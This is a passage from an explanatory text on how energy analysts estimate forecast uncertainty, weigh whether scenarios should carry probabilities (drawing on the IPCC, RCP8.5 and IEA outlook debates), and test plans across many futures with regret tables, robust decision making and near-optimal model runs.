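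Kaack and colleagues tested the approach on 18 quantities in EIA's annual outlooks, including oil production, electricity sales and the price of coal. They used data from 1985 to 2002 to estimate the spread of errors, then applied it to the outlooks published from 2003 to 2014. They left out 2009, when the updated reference case had no accompanying scenarios. For prices, they used logarithms, so that forecasting twice the true price counts as the same size of error as forecasting half of it.

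One study compared four ways of setting the range. Two used the list of past errors, either unchanged or shifted to put the reference case in the middle. The third fitted a normal distribution to the past errors. The fourth fitted a normal distribution to past changes in the quantity itself, which is useful when few old forecasts exist.

The scoring rule measures how far a forecast's probabilities lie from the outcome. A forecast scores badly if its range is narrow and misses the outcome, or if its range contains the outcome but is so wide that much of the probability falls on distant values. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error.

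The normal distribution fitted to past errors ranked first for 9 of the 18 quantities and did significantly better than EIA's published scenarios for nearly all of them. The scenarios were a weak comparison, because on average only 14% of the actual values fell between the lowest and highest scenarios. The width of that range also depends somewhat on how many scenarios EIA publishes, and the 2026 outlook has eleven.

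A forecast of no change was more accurate than EIA's reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities. This is weak evidence about the 2060s, because many energy trends happened to flatten during the test years. A forecast of no change would have done badly in the 1950s and 1960s, when American energy use grew quickly. Shifting the forecasts to correct for past bias made most of them worse and helped for only two quantities, coal production and household energy use.

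Kaack and colleagues recommended that EIA publish the standard deviation of its past errors. An EIA review of the outlooks from 1994 to 2018 gives these figures for horizons of up to 15 years, and EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* has a similar table. EIA redesigned its March 2026 review to compare whole sets of cases, but it also released a data file covering most cases since 2005 that analysts can use to calculate errors themselves.

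The method depends on future errors resembling past ones. Kaack and colleagues doubt that EIA's errors will, since the agency keeps changing its models and the energy system changes too. Lee and Scholtes show that the ranges are valid if the process behind the data is stationary, meaning its statistical pattern stays the same over time. In their tests, the ranges were fairly reliable up to ten steps ahead when they had more than 120 observations. An annual outlook would need more than a century to produce that many. Kaack and colleagues could test horizons of only about 12 years.

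### How common are extreme misses?

A normal distribution puts only about 0.3% of outcomes more than three standard deviations from the centre. Two studies from 1994 found that errors in energy projections did not follow this pattern. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, checked forecasts for more than 170 parts of the US energy sector and found that a normal distribution gave the wrong frequency for extreme outcomes. Triangular distributions, which analysts also use, were worse because they assign those outcomes zero probability.

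*Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) describes the test in more detail. Shlyakhter took EIA's projections for 1990 from the outlooks of 1983, 1985 and 1987, and treated half the distance between the low and high projections as one standard deviation. He left out about a quarter of the projections because their errors were too extreme for uncertain inputs to explain. Even among the rest, large errors were common, and the frequency of errors fell roughly exponentially with their size, much more slowly than in a normal distribution.

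Shlyakhter explains this by supposing that errors do follow a normal distribution, but that forecasters misjudge its width, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a factor of five. Mixing many normal distributions of different widths gives a curve with long tails. With the amount of misjudgement he estimates for energy projections, about three in ten outcomes would lie more than three stated standard deviations from the centre.

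He found a similar pattern in the United Nations' 1972 population projections for 1985, and a milder one in physicists' measurements of particles. Even the milder pattern greatly changes the estimated chance of rare events. When he applied it to a published estimate of sea-level rise, the chance of a rise of more than 150 centimetres by 2050 became 1.8%, about 3,400 times the original figure.

Farmer and Lafond found little sign of long tails in their forecasts of technology costs, but they compared errors with the past volatility of the costs, whereas Shlyakhter compared errors with the ranges that forecasters had published. At least part of the long tail in energy projections therefore probably comes from published ranges that were too narrow. An analyst who bases the range on past errors has already corrected for some of that narrowness, and multiplying the range by a large safety factor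 would correct for the same problem twice.

In a master's thesis, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, Agovic (2026) repeated Kaack's comparison on EIA's monthly forecasts, which look up to two years ahead. This time, for prices, the actual list of past errors generally did better than the normal distribution, which understated the chance of extreme spikes. Monthly forecasts over twenty years supply far more errors than an annual outlook does, and it is hard to learn much about one-in-a-hundred events from only thirty errors. The normal distribution may have done better in Kaack's test partly because there were too few data to show where it fails.

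### A range for 2060

The ministry's analyst has no record of errors at 34 years, so any range based on past errors has to be extrapolated from shorter horizons. EIA's errors for total energy use averaged about 4% at horizons of 10 to 13 years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5% if the errors are normally distributed. The analyst could assume that the standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon, as it would if only random shocks mattered, or in direct proportion to the horizon, as it would if the main problem were a wrong trend.

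The random-walk formula also works for demand. Suppose that electricity demand in the invented country varies by about 3% a year around its trend and that the ministry has 30 years of data. The possible 95% ranges around 150 terawatt-hours, rounded to the nearest 5, are then:

| Method | Range for 2060 (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|
| Past errors, growing with the square root of the horizon | 125 to 175 |
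| Past errors, growing in proportion to the horizon | 100 to 200 |
| Random walk, plain formula | 90 to 250 |
| Random walk, with the autocorrelation of 0.63 found for technology costs | 75 to 295 |

All four methods are defensible, and the widest range is more than four times as wide as the narrowest. The analyst's range of 90 to 240 is close to the one the plain random walk gives.

The forecasts of the 1970s are a reason to prefer the wider ranges. The official forecast of 1972 was 1.9 times the actual figure after 28 years. If the forecast of 150 terawatt-hours were too high by the same factor, demand in 2060 would be about 78 terawatt-hours, which only the last range includes. Judging by EIA's later errors, a miss as large as the one in 1972 had less than a one in a thousand chance of happening, even if errors grew in proportion to the horizon. The later errors are therefore probably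 too small to be the only basis for the range.

For a 34-year forecast of electricity demand, the analyst should probably start with a range of about 75 to 295 terawatt-hours and narrow it only for a specific reason. A physical limit can justify lowering the top. If grid companies could not build enough lines to carry more than 250 terawatt-hours by 2060, the range can stop there. No similar limit applies to the bottom, because a recession or very efficient appliances could reduce demand without any new power lines.

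## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

The analyst gave the range of 75 to 295 terawatt-hours a probability of 95%, but published scenarios rarely include probabilities. The ministry might receive three scenarios, with demand in 2060 at 110, 150 and 200 terawatt-hours, and no indication of which to plan for. In 2001, climate researchers argued publicly over whether scenario writers should assign probabilities.

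The argument began with 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100, which the IPCC published in 2000. The scenarios assumed no new climate policy and differed in population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC declined to call any of them more likely than another. When it combined them with climate models, it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

### The case for probabilities

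Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that nobody could tell from this range whether 5.8°C was a remote possibility or a serious threat. A government needs to know that before it decides how much to spend on prevention. Schneider argued that if specialists don't state their judgement, people who know less have to guess.

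Readers usually guess that all the scenarios are equally likely. With three scenarios, a reader in the ministry would put the chance of demand around 200 at one in three. If the publisher then adds a fourth scenario at 210, to explore faster electrification, the same reader would put the chance of demand around that level at one in two, although nothing in the country has changed. Wigley and Raper formally made the same assumption in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), giving the IPCC's scenarios equal weight and calculating a 90% probability that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C. Within a year or so, the scenarios had probabilities anyway, which depended on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC's team had happened to write.

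Decisions also imply probabilities, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose the ministry can build a power line for 2 billion dollars. The line will save 10 billion in emergency measures if demand in 2060 exceeds 170 terawatt-hours, and nothing otherwise. If the ministry cares only about the average cost, the line is worth building when the chance of such high demand is above 20%. A minister who refuses to build it is acting as if the chance were lower, even if the minister thinks nobody can put a number on it.

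In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use...* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith added a psychological argument. Scenarios usually come with a detailed storyline. Most people find a story more probable as it gains detail, although each extra detail can only make it less probable. A storyline with ten assumptions, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A vivid story also makes it harder to think of other ways the same outcome could happen.

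Professional forecasters make this mistake too. At a forecasting congress in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

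Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to rely less on storylines and to put probabilities on ranges of the quantities that matter. It also makes little sense to ask for the probability of a scenario in which demand follows one exact path for 34 years, because such a scenario has practically no chance of coming true. An analyst can instead estimate the probability that demand in 2060 will be between 140 and 160 terawatt-hours.

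### The case against

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the IPCC's scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain world* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences normally rest on repeated observations, but nobody can rerun the 21st century to count how often emissions double. Emissions depend on people's choices, and the assumptions in a scenario depend on one another, so an analyst can't estimate a probability for each assumption separately and multiply them. A probability for a scenario would therefore be an expert's opinion that looked like a measurement, and policymakers might use it to dismiss futures that deserved attention.

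Forecasters can give useful probabilities to events that have no frequency. Tetlock's forecasters did so for cases of nuclear proliferation, each of which would happen once or not at all. But nobody has a comparable track record for emissions in 2100, so nobody can check whether experts who call a scenario 10% likely are well calibrated.

The point about choice is stronger, though it depends on who is reading. A government doesn't need an analyst to estimate the probability that it will phase out gas heating, because it can decide. A company that makes gas boilers does need that probability, because the decision is outside its control. The IPCC writes for governments, which control much of the world's emissions together but little individually. This is probably why both sides found their own position obvious.

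### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

The next generation of climate scenarios also came without probabilities, and the way studies used one of them, RCP8.5, is the best evidence for Schneider's side. In RCP8.5, greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Its developers assumed a large population, slow improvement in technology and no climate policy, and its emissions were near the top of the published range for scenarios without such policy. Hundreds of studies nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more.

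In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the high-emissions pathway RCP8.5 as business as usual. They noted that it requires the world to burn about five times as much coal by 2100, which is more than some estimates of all recoverable coal. Policies already in place suggested warming of around 3°C this century, well below the nearly 5°C typical of RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters accepted that researchers could still use the pathway, but wanted them to label it an unlikely worst case and to say how likely the various scenarios were.

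Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy disagreed in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had come within 1% of the pathway, and that RCP8.5 was also the closest match to emissions projected up to 2050 under the IEA's policy scenarios. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land use, such as deforestation, and that fossil fuel emissions were running below the pathway. Their argument was stronger on this point, because they had objected to the pathway's assumptions about coal, and a match in total emissions does not show that those assumptions are right.

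A better defence of RCP8.5 is that warming may cause soils and forests to release more carbon than models project, so greenhouse gas concentrations could reach high levels even with lower emissions. The IPCC's 2021 assessment described the likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 as low, given recent developments in energy, but did not rule out such high concentrations. Scientists can also use RCP8.5 to study how an ice sheet responds to extreme heat, regardless of how likely the scenario is.

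Two papers imply very different probabilities for RCP8.5. In *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* (2017), Raftery and colleagues built a statistical model of population, income and carbon use. Their 90% range for cumulative emissions did not reach RCP8.5, which implies a chance of about 5% or less. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (2018), Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding the pathway's concentrations at more than 35%, partly on the basis of a survey of economists. The papers measured slightly different things, but a planner who had read only one would have been badly misled about how much experts agreed, as Grübler and Nakicenovic had warned. Still, a planner who read both could see the disagreement and ask which assumptions caused it, but could not have learned of it from the label "business as usual".

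In the newest set of climate scenarios, Van Vuuren and colleagues judged emissions as high as those in the successor to RCP8.5 to be implausible, because renewable power has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. Their highest scenario is therefore lower than before. The scenarios have plain names such as High, Medium and Low, but still no probabilities. Leaving out a pathway because it is implausible is also a judgement about probability, however, so Van Vuuren and colleagues have in effect set an upper limit to the plausible range without saying which part of that range is most likely.

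### The International Energy Agency's scenarios

Energy companies and ministries meet the same problem every autumn, when the IEA publishes its *World Energy Outlook*. The IEA built the 2025 edition around three main scenarios and stated that none was a forecast:

| Scenario | What the IEA assumes | World oil demand in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Governments keep the laws and regulations they have already adopted and add none; new technologies spread cautiously | Rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050 |
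| Stated Policies | Governments also carry out many policies they have formally proposed or set out in official strategies, but do not automatically meet aspirational targets | Levels off at 102 million around 2030, then declines slowly |
| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | The energy system stops adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, on balance, by 2050; the IEA works out what that would require | Falls much faster |

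The Net Zero scenario needs a probability least, because it describes a route to a goal. The other two work forwards from present conditions, which makes them look like forecasts. Stated Policies even relies on judgements of likelihood, since the IEA includes a planned policy only if it thinks the government will probably implement it (Evans and Nam, 2025, *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*). Readers see the resulting oil demand, but not how confident the agency was about each policy.

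The IEA dropped its Current Policies scenario in 2020, when it found it "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing, and brought it back in 2025. Its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) explains that the agency ended the scenario amid the turmoil of the pandemic, and that it was worth revisiting now that the pandemic and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had passed. Evans and Nam emphasise a different cause, months of pressure from the Trump administration. The United States provides 14% of the agency's budget, and American officials had complained that scenarios with an early peak in oil demand discouraged investment. The agency's own reason explains why it could bring the scenario back, but doesn't explain well why it did so in 2025 rather than 2024.

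Investors' groups and campaigners attacked the decision. ACCR (2025), an Australian shareholder group, told investors not to treat Current Policies as "a credible investment signal", because it was implausible that governments would not even introduce policies they had committed to. In *International Energy Agency reanimates fossil fuels growth scenario* (2025), the investor campaign Follow This quotes its founder, Mark van Baal, who called the scenario a warning about a future that oil companies want. In Eco-Business' *More fossil fuels by 2050?*, Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists called it "entirely politically motivated". She also thought it irrational to imagine a scenario with 2.9°C of warming because no economy could thrive in such a world, which is a good reason to avoid that outcome but little evidence about its probability.

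ACCR had better evidence, from comparing successive versions of the Current Policies scenario. The supply of fossil energy up to 2040 was 11% lower in the 2025 version than in the 2015 version, and 8% lower than in the 2019 version. Governments kept passing laws, which changed the scenario's starting point. Anyone who had used the 2015 version as a forecast would have had to revise it downwards repeatedly.

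The opposite criticism came from Neil Atkinson, who once ran the IEA's oil division, and Adam Sieminski, who once ran EIA. In *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, Atkinson and Sieminski (2026) welcomed Current Policies as the more realistic baseline and called the assumptions behind Stated Policies unrealistic. They argued that governments were cutting subsidies for electric cars and postponing bans on petrol ones, and that fossil fuels still supplied about 81% of the world's energy in 2024, down from 87% in 2010. They could also point to a revision in Stated Policies, where the IEA had raised its figure for oil demand in 2050 by nearly 4 million barrels a day in a single year. Mark Mills, who directs the American research centre that published their critique, wrote in a foreword that many assumptions still leaned towards the "improbable and aspirational".

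These revisions are compatible. The IEA lowered one scenario over ten years and raised the other over one year, which would make sense if the truth lay between them. But the revisions show only that the IEA changed its assumptions, and oil demand in 2050 may still be outside both scenarios. Atkinson and Sieminski concede that policy priorities may change radically over 25 years, which is a good reason not to use Current Policies as a forecast either.

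Current Policies also does not describe a continuation of present trends. The IEA assumes that weak grids, lack of finance and other obstacles slow the spread of new technologies, so that the world adds about as much solar power each year until 2035 as it does today. If present trends continued, the additions would keep growing. Evans and Nam point out that, in addition, Japan and South Korea would have to not carry out their electricity plans, China would have to abandon provincial targets for clean power, and Brazil, Turkey and India would have to fail to introduce carbon trading as planned. Together these failures look very unlikely. But oil demand could reach 113 million barrels a day without most of them, for example if the world economy grew faster than the IEA assumes. An improbable storyline can therefore end in a fairly probable number, so Morgan and Keith's warning applies to critics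 of a scenario as well as to those who believe it.

The dispute was about likelihood, yet none of the parties gave a probability. If, for example, ACCR had put the chance that oil demand would exceed 105 million barrels a day in 2035 at 10%, and Atkinson and Sieminski had put it at 60%, investors could have seen how far apart they were, and anyone could have scored them in 2036. Without probabilities, readers looked for other hints about which scenario was more likely. Evans and Nam noted that Current Policies came first in the 2025 report, and counted how often each scenario appeared in the text (Stated Policies appeared most often, by a narrow margin). Journalists ignored the disclaimers. Eco-Business reported that the agency had "forecasted" rising demand for fossil fuels under a business-as-usual scenario, and Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through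 2050?* criticizes many similar headlines.

The quarrel is also an argument for the IEA's decision not to give probabilities. A government that will press an agency to revive a scenario would presumably also press it to raise that scenario's probability. If officials negotiated a figure of 40%, it would be worse than no figure, because readers would take it for the agency's honest opinion.

### The Hormuz crisis

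In 2026 the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The IEA called it the largest energy shock in history. But the main scenarios in the agency's next outlook, published on 19 November, had not changed much from the year before, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*.

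The IEA's two exploratory scenarios, Current Policies and Stated Policies, follow policies that governments have adopted or put forward, so neither includes laws that governments may pass in 2028 in response to the crisis. The IEA put such reactions in a separate Additional Response Case, in which governments worried about energy security speed up electrification and efficiency. *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that oil demand in this case is 97 million barrels a day in 2035, compared with just over 101 million in Stated Policies, and falls to 85 million by 2050. In the previous edition, Current Policies put 2050 demand at 113 million. An investor in an oil field with a life of 25 years therefore faces a gap of 28 million barrels a day, more than a quarter of present demand, and has no probability for either figure.

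Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, said he saw no "credible pathway" back to the prewar energy world. In effect, he gave that future a probability close to zero. He added that the effects would be deeper the longer the crisis lasted, which suggests that the IEA was mainly uncertain about how long the crisis would last.

One news report almost immediately presented the added case without its condition. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) reports that, in a case where serious risks to shipping persist, the need for oil shipments through the strait could fall from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million in 2035. Delgado and Arasu (2026), in *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'*, gave the same figures for the Associated Press, introducing them with "The IEA forecasts". They left out the condition,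 so their readers could not tell that the figures depended on those risks persisting.

### Between a full set of probabilities and none

Giving a scenario a range of probabilities is a compromise between giving it a precise probability and giving it none. The four error ranges that the ministry's analyst calculated for 2060 imply different chances that demand will exceed 170 terawatt-hours: roughly 7%, 22%, 31% and 36%. The 2-billion-dollar power line is worth building if that chance is above 20%, which is true under three of the methods. If the line cost 5 billion dollars, the threshold would be 50%, and the line would not be worth building under any of the four methods, so the ministry wouldn't need to settle which one was right. When the range straddles the threshold, as it does for the cheaper line, the disagreement matters, and the ministry can look for better evidence or for a plan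 that does tolerably well whatever the probability is.

Another compromise is to state probabilities that hold only under a given policy. In *Uncertainty Analysis of Climate Change and Policy Response* (2003), Webster and colleagues estimated that without climate policy the world would warm by 2.4°C between 1990 and 2100, with a 95% range of 1.0 to 4.9°C. They put probabilities on economic growth, technology and the climate's response, but not on government decisions. This answers much of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection about choice, though many of the probabilities still relied on expert judgement. Probabilities of this kind suit a reader who controls the policy, but a reader who does not, such as the boiler company, also needs to know how likely the policy is.

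Publishers can also give likelihoods for single quantities rather than storylines, as IIASA's team did in 1981 for world energy demand. In its 2025 outlook, the IEA similarly judged it "highly unlikely" that world coal demand would keep growing for decades, because renewable power is expanding and China's economy is becoming less dependent on coal. The IEA could make a similar judgment about oil, but it would have to be careful when combining likelihoods. If high electricity demand and cheap batteries each have a 30% chance, the chance of both is 9% only if they are independent, and cheap batteries probably raise electricity demand by making electric cars more attractive.

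For the ministry, the analyst should therefore assign probabilities to ranges of demand under each heating policy that parliament might adopt, rather than to the three storylines. The ministry cannot choose world battery prices, so the analyst should assign probabilities to those as well, based on past forecast errors rather than on the spread of published scenarios.

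## How can an analyst test whether a conclusion holds across many futures?

The ministry can compare plans without first agreeing how likely each future is. Suppose it has three ways to supply electricity until 2060. The gas-heavy plan relies on gas power stations, and the renewables-heavy plan on wind, solar and storage. The staged plan builds some of each now and leaves the rest for a decision in the 2030s. The analyst works out what each plan would cost, in billions of dollars, in three futures:

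| Plan | Cheap fuel | Dear fuel | Cheap storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-heavy | 80 | 140 | 120 |
| Renewables-heavy | 110 | 105 | 85 |
| Staged | 95 | 110 | 95 |

*Regret* is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the plan that would have been best in that future. If fuel is cheap, the best plan is the gas-heavy one at 80, so the staged plan, at 95, has a regret of 15. The full set of regrets is:

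| Plan | Cheap fuel | Dear fuel | Cheap storage | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-heavy | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Renewables-heavy | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Staged | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The staged plan is never the cheapest, but its worst regret is half that of the next-best plan. Its average cost over the three futures is 100, the same as for the renewables-heavy plan, so comparing simple averages would not have shown the difference.

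Now a critic points out that demand might collapse, perhaps because heavy industry leaves the country. In that future the gas-heavy plan costs 70, the renewables-heavy plan 120 and the staged plan 100. The plans' worst regrets become 35, 50 and 30 respectively. The staged plan still has the smallest, but only by 5, and the renewables-heavy plan drops from second place to last. If the collapse were deep enough to cut the cost of the gas-heavy plan to 60 while the staged plan still cost 100, the staged plan's worst regret would rise to 40 and the gas-heavy plan would have the smallest, at 35.

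A *scenario-bound result* holds only under the assumptions of one scenario or a few. "The renewables-heavy plan is cheapest" is an example, because it is true in only two of the four futures. An analyst who had looked only at those two would have found no exception. A *robust conclusion* holds across a wide, stated range of assumptions and models. "The staged plan never costs more than 30 billion above the best plan" is true in all four futures, so it may be robust, but four futures are hardly a wide range. Robustness depends on which futures were tested, so the analyst has to publish the list of futures with the conclusion.

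### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, turned this kind of comparison into a method for decisions that depend on events thirty or more years away. The three RAND researchers wanted to stop asking what the future will bring and ask instead which actions today will serve long-term interests. Their method, robust decision making, runs roughly as follows:

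1. List the plans, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them in a model.
2. Run every plan through a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions.
3. Calculate each plan's regret in each future.
4. Take the plan that looks best and search for futures in which it fails.
5. Revise the plan to deal with those failures, and go back to step 2.

Searching for failures matters most because people easily overlook facts that count against a plan they like. Lempert (2025) still warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the quest for predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous".

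Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on sustainable development over the 21st century. Their model simulated the economy, population and pollution of a rich North and a poor South. The plans were ways to speed up the fall in pollution per unit of economic output. The measures of success gave different weights to the environment and covered either the whole world or only the North, because people who disagree about those choices may rank the same outcomes differently.

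One modest plan, which sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by one percentage point a year in both regions, looked robust at first. It did well on every measure in three scenarios modelled on those of the Global Scenario Group, including one, called Barbarization, that otherwise ended badly. An analyst who had only these scenarios would have had good reason to recommend the plan. But the three scenarios covered a narrow range of futures. Over a wider range, and on the measure that counted the whole world and its environment, the plan failed badly wherever the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell.

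The team tried 16 fixed plans of this kind, and all of them failed badly in a wide range of futures. They then tried a plan that set a pollution target for 2010 and adjusted policy each year to reach it. It did better, but a computer search found futures in which the target was ruinously expensive. In the worst of them, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as expected from experience. So the team added a cost limit, which relaxed the policy whenever it cost a region more than 1% of its output. The resulting plan, called Safety Valve, had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures, or about 2%.

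Finally, the team asked RAND experts to think of surprises that might make Safety Valve fail. The experts suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares nothing for nature. With the technological leap, regret was high in 61 of 2,264 futures, hardly worse than before.

Lempert and colleagues did not recommend Safety Valve, and their model was much too simple to support a recommendation. The demonstration is better evidence about the method than about the policy, because each failure led to a specific change in the plan. A single forecast of pollution in 2100 would not have shown them what to change.

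### Finding what the failures have in common

A list of 51 bad futures is of little use to a minister, who needs to know what to watch for. *Scenario discovery* searches the runs for a few conditions that predict failure. Suppose the ministry's analyst runs the staged plan through 1,000 futures and it fails in 100 of them. The search might show that failures cluster where demand in 2060 is below 90 terawatt-hours and gas is cheap. If 80 runs meet both conditions and the plan fails in 60 of those, then:

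- *coverage*, the share of all failures that the conditions capture, is 60 ÷ 100 = 60%
- *density*, the share of runs meeting the conditions that are failures, is 60 ÷ 80 = 75%

The usual algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts away a thin slice at the high or low end of one input, choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. Density rises as the cuts go on, but coverage tends to fall because the slices contain some failures, so the analyst has to choose when to stop.

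EMA Workbench's software tutorial, *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, uses an example in which 89 of 882 runs are cases of interest. The algorithm finds a set of six conditions that 45 runs meet. All 45 are cases of interest, so density is 100%, but coverage, the share of all cases of interest that meet the conditions, is only 51%. Because few ministers would remember six conditions, two conditions with a density of 75% might well be more useful. Accuracy matters to users too, though. In behavioural experiments reported in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) found that people preferred more accurate scenarios.

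Coverage and density are proportions of simulated runs, not real-world probabilities, and they depend on how many runs the analyst chose to make with cheap gas. If a set of conditions has a coverage of 60%, it accounts for 60% of the failures in the simulation, but it may account for more or less than 60% of the real risk.

Once planners have found the conditions, they can reuse them as a scenario for testing other strategies. The 2013 California Water Plan did this with strategies for supplying cities, farms and rivers in the Central Valley, according to Uncertain Futures, a website on such methods.

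### An energy example: taxes and subsidies

David Robalino and Robert Lempert applied an early version of the approach to climate policy in *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (2000). They asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise low-emission technologies. The answer depends partly on how quickly businesses learn about new technologies from one another, which is hard to measure.

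Robalino and Lempert's model contained many simulated producers, each choosing between energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions based on its own experience and what it could learn from others. Thirty inputs were uncertain. They kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced economic growth and the market shares of energy technologies from 1950 to 2000, and from these assembled a varied set of 1,611 futures. Emissions in the middle of the 21st century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures, so a good fit to fifty years of history left emissions over the next fifty highly uncertain.

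The study compared four plans across 1,611 futures: a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. Combining the tax and the subsidy was robust whether judged by its worst regret or by the range of assumptions under which it did well. A single forecast of emissions could not have answered the question nearly as well, because it would have covered only one of those futures. The result still comes from one model and a comparison of only four plans.

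### Plans that cost almost the same

Many energy models calculate the cheapest possible system, and modellers report it as the answer. Often another system costs only slightly more and looks completely different. A search for *near-optimal alternatives* looks for such systems deliberately. If the lowest possible cost is *C*, the analyst allows the cost to rise by a small fraction *ε* and calculates the smallest amount of, say, solar power that satisfies

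cost ≤ (1 + *ε*) × *C*

and then the largest amount. Anything in between is also affordable, provided the rest of the system adjusts.

In *Broad ranges of investment configurations for renewable power systems*, Neumann and Brown (2023) did this for a fully renewable European electricity system. They also varied the costs of wind, solar, batteries and hydrogen storage, using the Danish Energy Agency's optimistic and pessimistic figures for 2050. The analysis took more than 50,000 optimisation runs.

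The cheapest system cost between 160 and 220 billion euros a year, depending on the technology costs. It had between 350 and 950 gigawatts of solar power and between 600 and 1,100 of wind. Once Neumann and Brown allowed slightly higher costs, the choice became much wider:

| Part of the system | What is possible near the lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Solar power | Anything from 100 to 1,000 gigawatts, within 8% of the lowest cost, in 90% of the cost cases |
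| Wind power, total | 900 gigawatts is very likely to fit within 3%; less than 600 rarely fits within 8% |
| Offshore wind | Probably none needed, for at most 4% extra |
| Batteries | None needed in 90% of cases, for at most 4% extra |
| Transmission grid | Anything from 30% more capacity than today to three times today's, within 8% |
| Hydrogen storage | Some needed in about three-quarters of cases, even at 8% extra |

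A government cannot pick the minimum from every row at once, because each minimum works only if the rest of the system makes up the difference. For example, with 6% extra to spend, a system with less than 200 gigawatts of solar power and less than 600 gigawatts of wind power is unlikely to work.

The conclusion "Europe should build 600 gigawatts of solar power" would depend on the scenario, because the cheapest amount depends on costs that nobody knows, and building a few hundred gigawatts more or less barely changes the total cost. The conclusion "a fully renewable system needs a lot of wind power and some new power lines" holds in nearly all the cost cases. Under this second conclusion, politicians can still respond to people who don't want turbines on land, since offshore turbines can often replace them at a small extra cost.

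The tests have gaps, most of which Neumann and Brown list. They used one year of weather, left out nuclear power and biomass, and did not let demand rise as cars and heating switch to electricity. They found that the need for new power lines was the least sensitive to cost uncertainty, but they had not varied the cost of power lines. Their range for the investment cost of solar power, 420 to 620 euros per kilowatt, is also narrow. The top is about one and a half times the bottom, whereas Way and colleagues' 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 spanned a factor of 20. The two cost measures differ, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap.

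Elder and colleagues cite this study as a good example of exploring uncertainty widely, but warn that hundreds of runs can give a false impression that nothing remains to explore. They want modellers to explain each result in real-world terms, so that people can test it without the model. Neumann and Brown do this for one of their findings. When hydrogen storage is cheap, the cheapest system has fewer new power lines, because a calm region can use energy stored during a windy week instead of electricity brought in from a windier region. An engineer could check this explanation against weather records.

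### When the model stops too early

A conclusion can hold at every fuel price and still result from a setting that nobody thought to vary. One such setting is the year in which an energy model has to stop. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how this end point can distort the choice of what to build shortly before it.

Suppose a wind farm costs 1,200 to build and nothing to run, while a gas plant with the same output costs 300 to build and 50 a year to run, and both last 30 years. Over their full lives, the wind farm costs 1,200 and the gas plant 1,800. But if the ministry's model stops in 2050 and whichever is built opens in 2045, the model counts only five years of running costs. The wind farm still costs 1,200 but the gas plant only 550, so gas would look cheaper even if fuel prices tripled.

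Modellers can reduce the distortion by crediting each plant with its remaining value at the end, or by spreading its cost over its lifetime. According to Ruiz Manuel and colleagues, neither method removes it completely, and a model should run past the year of interest. They also point to the discount rate. A cost of 1,000 euros in 2050 counts as 671 euros in 2010 at a rate of 1%, but only 22 euros at 10%. For a question about the 2060s, the analyst should therefore vary the end year and the discount rate as well as the price of gas. Any result that favours gas should be treated with suspicion if it disappears when the model runs to 2090.

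### Who picks the futures, and other objections

An analyst who wanted the renewables-heavy plan to win could leave out the futures with cheap fuel and collapsing demand, and the plan would then have no regret. To prevent this, Lempert and colleagues recommend including too many futures rather than too few. People can remove an absurd future later if they see that a result depends on it, but they are unlikely to notice a missing one. Opponents of a plan can also add their own futures, as the ministry's critic did.

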